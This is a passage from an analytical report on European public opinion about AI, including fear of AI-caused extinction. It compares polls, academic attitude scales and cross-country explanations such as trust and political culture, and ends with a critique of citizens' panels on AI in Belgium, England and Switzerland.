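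The label "moderate" has the opposite effect. It has no number attached and seems to have been the middle option on Public First's scale, with a very low risk as the next option down, so anyone who thought the risk was low, but not very low, had to choose between the two. People without a firm view also tend to choose the middle of a scale. But the label can't fully explain the difference between the polls, because 35.7% of French respondents saw a significant or near-certain risk, more than twice the highest share that picked AI in any country in YouGov's poll.

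Differences between the countries hardly matter. All six of Public First's were among YouGov's nine, which also included Denmark, Italy and Australia.

Measuring a trend requires asking the same question at different dates, as YouGov has done in Britain with its ranking question. In 2016, 5% of Britons picked AI. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) reports a sudden rise after six years of tracking, in the months when ChatGPT and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction were in the news. The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2024) puts the 2023 share at about 17%. The share was at most 16% in August 2025, so the rise seems to have stopped after 2023. Fear may well have grown again in 2026, but to find out, pollsters would have to repeat a question they had asked before September.

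Surveys can also avoid the vagueness of "moderate" by asking for a number. Rethink Priorities reports that when researchers asked Americans how likely AI was to cause extinction by 2100, the most common answer was about 1% but the median was about 15%. Many people have no feel for small probabilities, though, and may write 15% to mean "not very likely". The answers still show how much disagreement a word like "moderate" can hide, since one person may use it to mean a 2% chance and another a 25% chance.

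### What academic scales add

Psychologists have tried to measure attitudes to AI with several statements instead of a single question. Sindermann, Sha and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Attitude Towards Artificial Intelligence*, introduced a short questionnaire called the ATAI scale. Respondents rate five statements from 0 for strong disagreement to 10 for strong agreement:

- I fear artificial intelligence.
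- I trust artificial intelligence.
- Artificial intelligence will destroy humankind.
- Artificial intelligence will benefit humankind.
- Artificial intelligence will cause many job losses.

The researchers gave the scale to 461 people in Germany, 84 in the UK and 413 in China. In all three countries the answers formed two clusters, which the researchers named acceptance and fear. People who agreed that AI will destroy humankind also tended to say that they fear AI and that it will eliminate many jobs. In Germany, people who scored higher on fear were less willing to use products such as self-driving cars and voice assistants.

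This suggests that poll answers about the end of humanity partly reflect people's attitudes to AI in general. Someone who resents the technology for other reasons may agree more strongly that it will destroy humankind, without having any particular disaster in mind. The link could also come from people who are frightened because they expect a disaster, and correlations between answers given at the same time can't separate the two explanations.

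The scale cannot be used to estimate how many Germans or Britons fear extinction. About three-quarters of the participants in both countries were women, and 84 Britons are too few to represent the country. The item is also worded as a definite prediction. Someone who thinks there is a one in ten chance that AI kills everybody ought to disagree that it "will" do so, even though that person is very worried by most standards.

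For *What does the public think about artificial intelligence?* (2023), Brauner and colleagues in Germany asked 122 people to rate 38 statements about what AI might bring, both for likelihood and for how they would feel about it. Threats to cybersecurity, which people already know from stolen passwords and hacked accounts, came out as the most critical because participants thought them very likely and liked them least.

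In a larger study by Brauner and colleagues, *Mapping public perception of artificial intelligence* (2025), 1,100 Germans rated 71 scenarios, on subjects from medical care to warfare, for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. Participants considered many of the scenarios likely, but also risky and of limited benefit. Perceived risk and benefit together accounted for about 96% of the variation in the value ratings, and benefit had the larger influence. Perceived likelihood made no significant difference to those ratings.

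Germans in this study evidently distinguished between "risky" and "likely". This makes answers to Public First's question hard to interpret, because it used the word "risk" for one of the worst possible outcomes. A respondent who calls the risk significant may mean that the outcome is probable, that it would be terrible, or both. Asking about likelihood and severity separately, as Brauner and colleagues did, would show which.

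### Pausing AI and banning superintelligence

Public First also asked whether developers should pause work on the most advanced models, because AI is already good enough and a pause would reduce the risks, or continue in order to gain "significant benefits". Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in the UK, and support for continuing ranged from about 31% to 40%. In France, 48.3% supported a pause and 33.4% supported continuing.

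Press reports describe support for a pause differently. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, from Romania, reports that a majority of adults want one, whereas To Pontiki's *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (2026), from Greece, reports a relative majority, meaning the most common answer but not necessarily over half. The Greek wording is the accurate one, because support exceeded 50% only in the UK, and by less than the margin of error.

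The pause option included a reason for pausing, which was that today's AI is good enough. A person who is happy with today's chatbots and sees no need for better ones could choose it without worrying about catastrophe. Another might want a pause because today's AI is so unreliable, but would have to accept the claim that it is good enough. The shares of respondents who chose a pause are therefore a poor measure of fear, even though they are not far below the shares who said they saw at least a moderate risk.

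Earlier polls on regulation rarely asked respondents to weigh it against a serious drawback. Public First did better by asking whether people would accept their country falling behind others in AI if that meant more responsible and safer development. In the UK, 53% would, slightly more than had chosen the pause. The French were almost evenly divided, with 42.6% accepting and 40.2% unwilling to fall behind even if keeping up meant taking risks. Among French men, 50.3% were unwilling, compared with 31% of women. The drawback in this question is still a national one, and respondents may not expect it to affect them personally.

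In France, support for a pause differed less by party than by sex. Clubic reports that 55.8% of people who intended to vote for the left-wing New Popular Front supported a pause, compared with 50.6% for the centrist Ensemble and 48.4% for the far-right National Rally.

In another British poll from the same month, Opinium found that 37% wanted to pause development of the most powerful systems until stronger safeguards were in place, and 18% wanted to stop it altogether, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. The 55% total is close to Public First's 51% despite quite different wording, so it is fairly safe to conclude that about half of Britons wanted some kind of halt in September 2026. Most of them would let development resume once stronger safeguards were in place.

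Campaign groups have paid for some of the polling on this subject. YouGov lists a January 2025 survey for ControlAI, which campaigns against developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Time reported that 60% of the Britons surveyed favoured outlawing "smarter-than-human" AI. A client can choose which questions a pollster asks and which answers to publicise, so this figure needs support from polls with a different sponsor. The Opinium and Public First results give it some support, though neither firm asked about machines smarter than people. ControlAI's poll does at least show that many Britons were willing to agree to a drastic restriction some 20 months before the warnings of September 2026.

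### Settled fear or an answer on the spot

People readily answer survey questions about things they have never considered, using whatever comes to mind, and might answer differently a week later. If Europeans have a settled fear of AI catastrophe, it should come up without much prompting, persist when the question is reworded, and affect what they do. The evidence on each point is mixed.

YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reports a British poll from the week of the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, when warnings about human survival filled the news. Only 18% said their first thought about AI concerned the risk to humanity's survival, while 50% thought first of everyday life, such as jobs and society. In Public First's 15-country survey from earlier in 2026, however, many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control" as a major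 source of anxiety, according to GZERO Media.

Some people will also say they are concerned about almost any disaster when asked to rate it. When YouGov asked Americans to rate nine possible causes of extinction one at a time, 25% were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion, and one in ten were that concerned about all nine. Some of the people who see a moderate risk from AI would presumably see one from most things. But respondents did make rough distinctions, which is evidence against dismissing their answers altogether. More were concerned about AI than about an asteroid (37%) or aliens, and 17% weren't concerned about any of the nine.

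Public First's finding that 12% of respondents think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity calls for more caution than the other results, because bogus respondents of the kind Pew described could inflate such an extreme answer. Some of the 12% no doubt meant it, but others may have clicked on the most dramatic option or taken "destroy humanity" to mean harms such as the effect of screens on their children.

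Belief that AI will cause human extinction also has surprisingly little effect on people's priorities, at least in the United States. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue. They may be sincere, since people can believe in a danger but think it is distant or that no politician will do anything about it. Still, it is hard to believe that a quarter of American voters expect everyone to die soon and care more about issues such as prices.

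Opinium's British poll has the most direct evidence on behaviour. Almost one in four people said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of the warnings, and most of these had only cut down. People's own accounts of what they did and why are often unreliable. Someone who had grown bored with a chatbot, for example, might prefer to say the warnings were the reason. Records of use before and after the warnings would be much stronger evidence.

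On balance, the polls suggest that people feel a sincere but vague unease about AI, rather than holding a precise belief or simply making up an answer. Majorities express concern to different pollsters, and in the United States, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found a similar share, 73%, concerned about a potential threat to human survival. But Social Europe reported that four in ten people in several European countries are neutral or undecided on whether AI is good or bad, so most of them are unlikely to have worked out how probable extinction is. How high a number the polls report depends largely on the wording of the question. Interviewing the same people twice, a few months apart, would show how many have a firmer view.

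Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American think tank, has another explanation for Public First's results. He calls them a classic technology panic, in which people have heard frightening stories about AI but have not yet felt its benefits, and he expects the fear to ease as they gain experience with it. He points out that in every country but Spain, at least a third of respondents had rarely or never used AI. Spain's lower level of fear fits his account, but the differences between French age groups do not. Only 4.8% of French respondents aged 18 to 24 never use AI, compared with 22% of all French respondents, yet this age group was the most in favour of a pause, at 55.3%. It probably included only about 200 people, so its support may not really be higher than that of older groups, but these figures show no sign that using AI had reassured its members.

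## Differences between countries and what political culture explains

In autumn 2025, a YouGov poll of eight European countries found Britons the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society and Spaniards the most optimistic. Earlier that year, Pew Research Center had found Britons and Spaniards equally concerned about AI, and Italians much more concerned than either. Many of the differences between European countries change from one survey to the next. Political culture, which commentators often use to explain such differences, can explain only the lasting ones, because it consists of a people's lasting beliefs about the state, experts, markets and each other.

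### Two surveys, two rankings

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports on telephone interviews that Pew held in ten European countries between January and April 2025. Interviewers asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned than excited was 50% in Italy, 47% in Greece, 39% in the UK and Spain, 37% in Poland, 35% in France, 34% in the Netherlands, 33% in Hungary, 31% in Sweden and 29% in Germany.

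In the autumn, YouGov asked about AI's impact on society in general, and English and colleagues report the results as net scores. Seven countries appear in both surveys. In this table, rank 1 is the most worried country.

| Country | More concerned than excited (Pew) | Rank | Net effect on society (YouGov) | Rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 50% | 1 | +3 | 6 | 25 |
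| UK | 39% | 2.5 | −23 | 1 | 2.25 |
| Spain | 39% | 2.5 | +20 | 7 | 20.25 |
| Poland | 37% | 4 | +1 | 4 | 0 |
| France | 35% | 5 | −13 | 2 | 9 |
| Netherlands | 34% | 6 | +2 | 5 | 1 |
| Germany | 29% | 7 | −5 | 3 | 16 |

The rank correlation is 1 when two surveys put the countries in the same order, −1 when the orders are opposite, and about 0 when they are unrelated. For *n* countries whose squared rank differences add up to *D*, it is

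1 − 6*D* / ( *n*(*n*² − 1) ) = 1 − (6 × 73.5) / (7 × 48) = −0.3

With only seven countries, a correlation weaker than about 0.8 in either direction could plausibly be due to chance, so this one doesn't show that the two surveys rank countries in opposite orders. If we also score each country in Pew's survey by subtracting the concerned share from the excited share, the correlation moves to about zero. The Pew ranking therefore doesn't help predict the YouGov ranking.

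The "equally both" option explains some of this. In Germany 53% chose it, compared with 38% in Spain, so Spain had more concerned respondents and also slightly more excited ones (19% against 17%). Counting only concerned respondents makes the public seem more fearful in countries where more people choose one side.

The surveys also reached different people. Pew telephoned a sample of the population, while YouGov draws on an online panel, and people who are seldom online worry more. In Greece, 59% of people aged 50 and over were more concerned than excited, compared with 18% of those under 35, the widest age gap in Pew's 25 countries. Young Greeks were the least concerned young adults in the ten European countries. Greece was not in YouGov's poll, but a poll that missed many older Greeks could place the country near the bottom of the ranking instead of near the top. Italy's result is harder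 to explain this way, because young Italians were also the most concerned in their age group, at 34%.

### The contrasts that hold

Spain is more favourable to AI than France in almost every survey. Politico and Cluster17's *Pan-European Pulse* (2026), an online poll of 6,698 people in six EU countries, asked in March 2026 whether AI would bring society more benefits or more risks, with no neutral option. The share expecting more benefits was 63% in Spain, 53% in Germany and Poland, 48% in Italy, 42% in Belgium and 36% in France. *Artificial Intelligence across Europe* (2023) had already found that almost 80% of people in Spain and Romania approved of AI, but fewer than half in France. Romania was again close to Spain in YouGov's autumn poll, at +17. Pew is the exception, with equal net scores for Spain and France.

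Britons are on average more negative about AI than people on the continent, though the gap varies between surveys. The polling firm Mandate surveyed nearly 14,000 people in the United States, the UK and seven continental countries, and Social Europe reports that 46% of Britons said AI's effects on society were already negative, compared with 35% on the continent. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports results from the latest AI Monitor, a yearly survey that now covers 32 countries, in which 62% of Britons said that products using AI made them nervous, against an average of 50%, and only 29% were excited. The Ipsos average includes enthusiastic Asian countries, so it is a weaker comparison with the continent than Mandate's. In the Pew survey, British concern was only four points above the median for the other nine European countries.

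Few other contrasts between countries are as reliable. Pew's survey found the most concern in Italy and the least in Germany, but in YouGov's survey Italy's score was slightly positive and Germany's was negative.

Even Spain's ranking depends on the subject. More than 40% of Spaniards told IE University that technological change was happening too fast, compared with 33% across ten countries. Only 38% of Spaniards told Politico and Cluster17 that they would be comfortable with driverless taxis or buses in their area, compared with about half of Germans and Italians. Just 29% of Spaniards and 28% of Germans feared that AI could significantly change or replace their job within ten years, compared with 51% of the French.

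National opinion can also move quickly. The *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026), a yearly collection of AI statistics, includes earlier rounds of the Ipsos survey. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose by 12 percentage points in Germany, 10 in France and 5 in Britain. Political culture changes slowly, so it can hardly have caused a 12-point rise in three years.

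### Trust in whoever regulates AI

People may worry less about AI if they think somebody competent is in charge of it, and Pew's figures seem to fit this idea. Trust in one's own country to regulate AI effectively was highest in Germany (70%) and the Netherlands (68%), where concern was fairly low, and lowest in Italy (37%) and Greece (22%), where concern was highest. Across the ten European countries, the rank correlation between trust and concern is about −0.7, just strong enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. Without Greece and Italy, it weakens to −0.4, which could easily arise by chance.

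Ipsos also asked about trust in the spring of 2025 and got a very different ranking from Pew's. In the Ipsos figures that Stanford HAI reproduces, Poland came first among the European countries, with 61% trusting their government to regulate AI responsibly. The share was 39% in Britain and 33% in Hungary, although 57% of Britons and 56% of Hungarians told Pew that they trusted their country to do so. Across the nine European countries in both surveys, the rank correlation between the two measures is −0.3. Asking about "your government" rather than "your country" may explain some of the difference, because a Hungarian who opposed the government could still have some faith in the country's courts and agencies.

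The explanation therefore works or fails depending on which surveys a researcher combines. These are the rank correlations for the seven countries in the first table:

| | Trust in own country (Pew, telephone) | Trust in own government (Ipsos, online) |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern about AI (Pew, telephone) | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Positive view of AI's effect on society (YouGov, online) | −0.2 | 0.7 |

Greater trust in regulators goes with calmer national attitudes to AI in Pew's data and when Ipsos is paired with YouGov, but not in the other two combinations. If trust really made a country's people calmer, the link should appear in all four. With so few countries, any of these figures could be due to chance, but the pattern suggests that how pollsters reach people and word their questions affects answers on trust and on AI in similar ways.

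The link is much clearer among individuals. In all ten European countries, people who were mainly excited about AI were more likely to trust their country to regulate it than people who were mainly concerned. The gap ranged from 16 points in Spain to 35 in Greece. Trust in regulation may make people less concerned, or people who like AI may see less for a regulator to get wrong. The University of Graz's *Gewinn und Gefahr* gives some reason to doubt that regulation is reassuring, as it reports that Austrians who considered AI particularly risky were hardly persuaded by additional safeguards.

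Pew's data contain one good piece of evidence that political culture matters. Only 51% of Greeks who were excited about AI trusted Greece to regulate it, less than the 56% of concerned Germans who trusted Germany. Feelings about AI therefore can't fully explain the difference in trust between the two countries. Greeks also trusted the EU (38%) more than their own country, whereas Poles trusted Poland (53%) more than the EU (44%).

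Some of this trust will presumably fade when governing parties lose elections, because in most of the countries their supporters were more trusting than other people. Trust in the EU to regulate AI mostly follows opinion of the EU itself. In Poland, 61% of people with a favourable view of the EU trusted it with AI, compared with 17% of those with an unfavourable view.

Spain doesn't fit the trust explanation. Only 36% of Spaniards told Politico and Cluster17 that they trusted their national government to handle their personal data responsibly, the lowest share in the six countries, yet Spain was the most favourable to AI. Belgians were the most trusting, at 56%, but the second least favourable to AI.

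Distrust of institutions might increase support for AI. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) distinguishes a "stewardship" pathway, in which people accept AI because they trust institutions to control it, from a "substitution" pathway, in which they welcome it as a replacement for officials they consider corrupt or incompetent. If both exist, trust can raise support for AI in one country and lower it in another, and a single correlation across countries would hide this. The paper's survey can't detect either pathway because it has no question about whether people would like AI to replace a particular institution.

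### Party and ideology

Supporters of right-wing populist parties are less likely than other voters to trust the EU to regulate AI effectively. The gap is widest in Germany, where Poushter and colleagues report that 43% of people who like the Alternative for Germany (AfD) trusted the EU to do so, compared with 78% of those who don't. The gap was 21 points for the Sweden Democrats, 17 for Reform UK, 14 for France's National Rally and 12 for the Dutch Party for Freedom. Supporters of these parties generally trusted the United States more than other voters did. People on the right did too in most of the European countries surveyed. In Spain, 45% of people on the right trusted the US, compared with 21% of those on the left.

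These opinions concern who should be in charge, and an AfD voter who distrusts Brussels may still be relaxed about chatbots. But there is little sign that the populist right is especially keen on AI. English and colleagues found that supporters of the Dutch Party for Freedom avoided AI more than supporters of other major Dutch parties, and 37% never used it for work. Voters for Vox in Spain and Brothers of Italy were also less likely to use AI than other voters in their countries, while supporters of the German Greens were among the most willing to use it. Age probably explains some of this, because Green supporters tend to be young. In Britain, where the sample was large enough to adjust for age, sex, class and education, supporters of the Conservatives and Reform UK were no more likely than other people to use AI every week.

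The Hungarian sociologist Tibor Dessewffy, who describes the Mandate survey in Social Europe, claims that left-wing hostility to AI is Anglo-American rather than European. In the US and the UK, 57% of progressive voters consider AI harmful, while comparable voters in Hungary, Poland and Spain mostly give positive or neutral answers.

If Dessewffy is right, the left could account for most of the difference in opinion between Britain and the continent. If the 57% figure for progressive voters applies to Britain, and two in five Britons are progressive voters, then about 39% of other Britons must see AI as harmful to produce the national figure of 46%. That is only slightly above the continental average of 35%.

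The evidence for the European half of the claim is weaker. Dessewffy names only three of the seven continental countries, leaving out France, Germany and Italy. One of the three is Spain, where almost every group is likely to be favourable to AI. French left-wing voters were also the most in favour of a pause in Public First's September poll, which does not suggest that they are comfortable with the technology.

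Another pollster's findings support the American half of the comparison. Public First (2026) found that Democrats account for much of Americans' unusually strong opposition to data centres, and that people who think AI is bad for society are considerably more opposed to them. These findings do not show whether the British left resembles the American left.

Ideology does seem to matter for whether people want rules. *Understanding support for AI regulation*, which modelled survey answers about EU regulation, found that support for legal requirements depended strongly on political alignment and on whether people thought existing policy was adequate. Party could explain a difference between countries only if their parties differed in size, or if similar parties took different positions on AI. Dessewffy makes the second kind of claim, which still leaves unexplained why British progressives would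 see AI so differently from Spanish ones.

### Closeness to the industry and to the English-language debate

Dessewffy answers that Europe isn't leading the race to build the most powerful systems. Most Europeans haven't seen job losses that people blame on AI, and few have a data centre planned nearby. In the Mandate survey, 63% of Americans said a data centre next door would be bad news, about two to three times the share in the European countries. People may find it easier to like a technology before they experience its downsides.

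Australia is not a leading developer of AI models, but Pew found Australians about as concerned as Americans (49% and 50%). That suggests the English-language debate affects concern more than having the industry nearby. In August 2025 YouGov found that 25% to 28% of people in Britain, the US, Canada and Australia expected AI's benefits to outweigh its drawbacks, compared with 42% in Denmark and 49% in Spain. Britons were also more pessimistic about AI's effect on creative culture, with a net score of −25, compared with +17 in Italy and +30 in Spain.

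However, reading English can't be enough to make people pessimistic. Danes and the Dutch generally read it well, but Danes were among the most favourable people in the August poll and the Dutch were neutral in the autumn. English-speaking countries weren't consistently the most pessimistic either, since France's autumn score of −13 was below those of Australia (−10) and Canada (−2). British newspapers may still influence their readers in ways that American websites don't influence Danes, but establishing this would require comparing the national presses.

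English and colleagues suggest that opinion in English-speaking countries may be an early warning of what EU countries will soon think. If so, French and German opinion should be moving towards the British view. Ipsos surveys from 2022 to 2025 show no sign of this. Optimism rose in all three countries, about twice as much in France and Germany as in Britain.

### Use of AI and national income

Britons use AI less than people in most other countries in these surveys, and Spaniards use it more. In the Mandate survey, 37% of Britons and 65% of Spaniards used a chatbot weekly. Within countries, users are much less worried than non-users. The University of Exeter reports that 48% of Britons who didn't use generative AI saw it as a threat to their job security, compared with 21% of those who did. In Hungary, the shares were 29% and 16%.

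Those figures allow a rough estimate of how much AI use could explain. If Britons used AI at the Spanish rate, 28% of them would become users. If using AI also had the full 27-point effect on each of them, the share of Britons who feel threatened would fall by about 8 points. This estimate is generous, since some non-users avoid AI because they dislike it. An 8-point change would matter, but closing the 43-point gap between Britain and Spain in YouGov's net scores would take the equivalent of about one Briton in five switching from a negative answer to a positive one.

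In other countries, heavier use of AI did not go with more positive views of it. The Dutch were the most frequent users in YouGov's autumn poll, with 43% using AI every week in their personal lives, but their score for its effect on society was only +2. Americans used AI slightly more than Romanians did (37% against 35%) and were 40 points more negative.

National income explains differences between continents better than differences within Europe. *WEIRD institutions and consumers perceptions of artificial intelligence in 31 countries* tested whether Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies see AI differently. It found fewer positive views in more Western countries and in those with more developed democratic institutions. Ipsos surveys similarly found that South-East Asians are among the most optimistic about AI, while Europeans and North Americans are less so. Within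 Europe, Pew's results don't follow this pattern. The four least concerned countries were Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands, which are rich and have strong institutions, and Hungary, which is much poorer.

Across Pew's 25 countries, national income per person correlated strongly (0.81) with the share of people who had heard a lot about AI. That share was 52% in France and 30% in Spain. In many of the countries, people who had heard a lot were more likely to be excited about AI, so differences between countries such as France and Spain don't show that people like AI less the more they hear about it. Studies of national differences have to separate patterns between countries from patterns between individuals, because the two can run in opposite directions.

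### How much of the variation is national

Multilevel models are the standard way to separate differences between countries from differences in who lives there. They use individual answers from many countries to estimate how opinions vary with people's traits and, at the same time, how much countries still differ after accounting for those traits. For example, if Italians are more worried than Swedes only because they are older, the difference should largely disappear when the model includes age.

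Researchers usually begin by asking how much of the total variation lies between countries:

national share = variance between countries / total variance

The poll by Politico and Cluster17 found some of the largest national differences, so it is a favourable case for explaining opinion by country. The share of people who expect more benefits than risks ranges from 36% to 63% across its six countries, and the variance of those six shares is about 0.0075. The total variance of a yes-or-no answer is about 0.25 when answers divide almost equally, as they do here. Differences between countries therefore account for about 3% of the variation. The other 97% is between people in the same country, so Spaniards who fear AI and French people who welcome it are both common.

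The Exeter study found the same divisions in countries with very different wages and welfare systems. People who don't use AI, people over 30 and people who call themselves working class were more likely to see AI as a threat to their jobs. In the UK, 58% of self-described working-class respondents felt threatened, compared with 32% of those who called themselves middle or upper class. That 26-point gap is almost as wide as the one between Spain and France in the Cluster17 poll.

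Flanders and Nungsari examined how values relate to views of AI, using provisional data from the World Values Survey, in which 40,960 people in 24 countries said whether AI was good or bad for humanity. They fitted models to all the countries together and to each one separately. General optimism about science and technology was the best predictor overall, and among the leading predictors in every country. Trust, education, openness and respect for experts also helped predict opinion, but in combinations that varied by country.

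They then sorted respondents into eleven groups with similar values and social positions, without using their views on AI or any information that would reveal their country. The share who thought AI was good for humanity ranged only from 49% to 62% across the groups. Even if half the respondents belonged to the most favourable group and half to the least favourable, group membership would account for less than 2% of the variation between individuals.

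Secular reasoning was associated with a better opinion of AI in one group and, less certainly, with a worse opinion in another. The most religious and traditional set of countries had the highest average opinion of AI but was not especially optimistic about science. A single score for how modern or cautious a national culture is cannot capture these combinations.

### Uncertainty avoidance

The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede gave national cultures a single score for "uncertainty avoidance", the extent to which people feel threatened by ambiguous or unknown situations. *Government regulation or industry self-regulation of AI* (Wilczek, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Eder, 2024) combined these scores with the answers of 7,855 people in ten European countries to a Eurobarometer survey of November 2019. People in countries with higher scores were more likely to worry that there would be nobody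 to complain to if AI went wrong, and that it would be unclear who was responsible. Those who worried about having nobody to complain to were more likely to want government regulation.

This has a great advantage over most cultural explanations, because the culture scores come from a separate source. But the evidence rests on few comparisons. The researchers also controlled for each country's media system, which sorted the ten countries into five pairs. Such a model can learn about uncertainty avoidance only from differences within each pair:

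| Pair of countries | Uncertainty avoidance scores | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland and the UK | 35 and 35 | 0 |
| Germany and Austria | 65 and 70 | 5 |
| Denmark and Sweden | 23 and 29 | 6 |
| Italy and France | 75 and 86 | 11 |
| Czech Republic and Poland | 74 and 93 | 19 |

Ireland and the UK have the same scores, so they add no usable variation. About two-thirds of the variation comes from the Czech Republic and Poland. Although the study has thousands of respondents, its conclusion about culture depends heavily on how Poles differed from Czechs in one month of 2019, and that difference could have many causes other than culture.

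Uncertainty avoidance scores also predict more recent opinion poorly. Britain has one of the lowest scores of the ten countries, so Britons should be relatively calm about a new and unpredictable technology, but they are among the most negative in Europe about AI. Poland has the highest score, but its opinion of AI is usually in the middle. The 2019 questions concerned two specific problems with accountability, and uncertainty avoidance may explain the answers to those questions better than it explains general opinions of AI.

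### Why ten countries cannot settle the question

Britain shows how hard it is to separate the explanations. Compared with people in most of the continent, Britons speak English, follow American news closely, live outside the EU, use AI less and, according to Ipsos, have little trust in their government to regulate AI. Any of these could explain why they are more negative. To tell them apart, researchers would need countries with some of these features but not others, such as an English-speaking European country where people use AI a great deal, but there are few such countries.

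A survey of 100,000 people in ten countries measures each country's opinion very precisely, but it still gives researchers only ten cases for explaining why the countries differ. With ten countries, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.65 to pass the usual significance test, which a worthless explanation will pass by chance 5% of the time. A researcher who tests six worthless explanations that are unrelated to each other has about a one in four chance that at least one will pass (1 − 0.95⁶ = 0.26). Testing all six on two different surveys raises the chance to nearly one in two.

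Filipovic and co-authors surveyed university students and found that those in the UK preferred decentralised, individualistic regulation of AI, while those in Poland preferred a more balanced approach. The researchers attribute this to the countries' different welfare states, but with only two countries to compare, religion, EU membership or the students' fields of study might explain it equally well. British adults as a whole also don't seem especially wary of government regulation, since they favoured it more than people in any of the seven EU countries in YouGov's trade-off question.

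Another problem is that people often infer "political culture" from the attitudes it is meant to explain. Ipsos' phrase "British reserve", for example, fairly describes a country where 62% are nervous about AI, but it doesn't explain why they are nervous. Trust in a country to regulate AI is only a slightly better explanation, because it is partly an opinion about AI. Even general optimism about science, the best predictor in the World Values Survey, is close to the attitudes it predicts, since AI is one of the first technologies that people now think of.

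A proper test of the cultural explanation would use a measure of culture that doesn't mention technology and predates ChatGPT, such as earlier data on trust in courts and civil servants. The measure would have to predict opinion in countries whose data didn't inform the explanation. The 27 countries in each Eurobarometer would be a better start than ten, although neighbouring countries resemble each other and so provide less evidence than 27 independent cases would.

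Language regions within a country could provide a sharper comparison. French-speaking and German-speaking Swiss share a federal government but read different newspapers, as do Belgium's French and Dutch speakers. If French speakers in Belgium were as pessimistic about AI as the French, while Dutch speakers were as neutral as the Dutch, the state would be an unlikely reason for the difference, and language or media would become the most likely explanations. Politico and Cluster17 interviewed 502 people in Wallonia and 504 in Flanders, enough to detect a difference of about 10 points, but published their answers on AI only for Belgium as a whole.

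## What people say in citizens' panels, focus groups and interviews

When people in Belgium, England and French-speaking Switzerland spent several days discussing AI, they talked mostly about jobs, fake images, dependence on machines and the power of technology companies. None of the three groups made a recommendation about human extinction, though two discussed weapons or war. Members tended to like AI better by the end, possibly in part because of the speakers the organisers chose.

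All three were citizens' panels, in which organisers select at most a few dozen people, partly by lot, to question experts and agree on recommendations. Focus groups and interviews are shorter and usually don't produce a joint text. All these methods let people raise subjects that pollsters didn't list and explain why they hold their views.

### How members were chosen

The Belgian government held its panel while it chaired meetings of EU ministers. In 2024 the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU published *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*, which contains the members' conclusions and the organisers' account of the process. The British People's Panel on AI, whose members all came from England, followed the Bletchley summit and the AI Fringe, a series of public events around the summit. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1* (Davies, 2023) describes how the organisers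 recruited the panel. The Swiss case comes from *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), by the AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne.

| | Belgium | England | French-speaking Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | February to April 2024 | October to November 2023 | November 2025 |
| Organiser | Foreign ministry | Connected by Data, which promotes public involvement in decisions about data | EPFL AI Center, with the University of Geneva |
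| People invited | 16,200 random addresses | An opt-in list | 7,000 random addresses |
| Volunteers | 1,170 | Over 490 | 177 |
| Members | 60 | 11 | 40 |
| Length | Six days | Four days | Four days |

Only 7% of the Belgians and under 3% of the Swiss who received a letter volunteered. The organisers then drew members from the volunteers to balance the group on traits such as age and sex. This balancing can't correct for any greater interest in AI among the volunteers. Before the Belgian panel began its work, members gave an average score of 4.9 out of 5 to the statement that AI has many useful applications. A random sample of Belgians would probably have been less unanimous.

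The Swiss organisers measured part of this effect. Of the 734 people who returned a questionnaire, 44% had a university-level education and 11% placed themselves on the political right, compared with 49% and 7% of those willing to attend. These differences are small, but about nine in ten of the people invited never returned the questionnaire, and they may differ much more from those willing to attend.

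### Who spoke to them

The Belgian organisers chose to start from what members thought and felt instead of giving an introductory lecture on AI. They then showed members 15 applications in fields such as health, defence and the media. Experts answered questions on all three weekends.

Petit and Oleart (2026), in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, argue that the panel served to build support for existing policies that suit large technology companies. They attended every weekend and found that the 40 or so experts came largely from research, consulting and business, with none from trade unions or critical digital-rights groups. A Microsoft employee sat on the panel's seven-member oversight committee. The organisers thought panel members had been very critical of AI in the early sessions, and changed the line-up for the last weekend to "re-balance" this. When a participant pointed out that speakers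 on AI in war often mentioned Ukraine but not Israel's actions against Palestinians, a moderator interrupted and moved on to someone else.

These are serious criticisms of the process, but what the members wrote only partly fits the conclusion, because they did not fully endorse EU policy. They called monopolies in AI a possible danger to democracy, suggested a robot tax and a universal basic income, and wanted financial penalties for suppliers whose systems fail an environmental and social test. They were surprised to learn that the AI Act treats deepfakes as low risk, and asked the EU to reclassify them as high risk. In its press release, *Citizens' panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics*, the Presidency acknowledges some difference between citizens' concerns and the Act.

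In Switzerland the main speaker was a professor from the EPFL AI Center, which was also the organiser. Members later asked for lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL as one possible recipient. They might have done so anyway, because 57% of the people who returned the questionnaire trusted universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, while 10% trusted technology companies to do so. Members also rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. Still, an organisation that stands to gain from a recommendation is a poor choice to supply the main expert.

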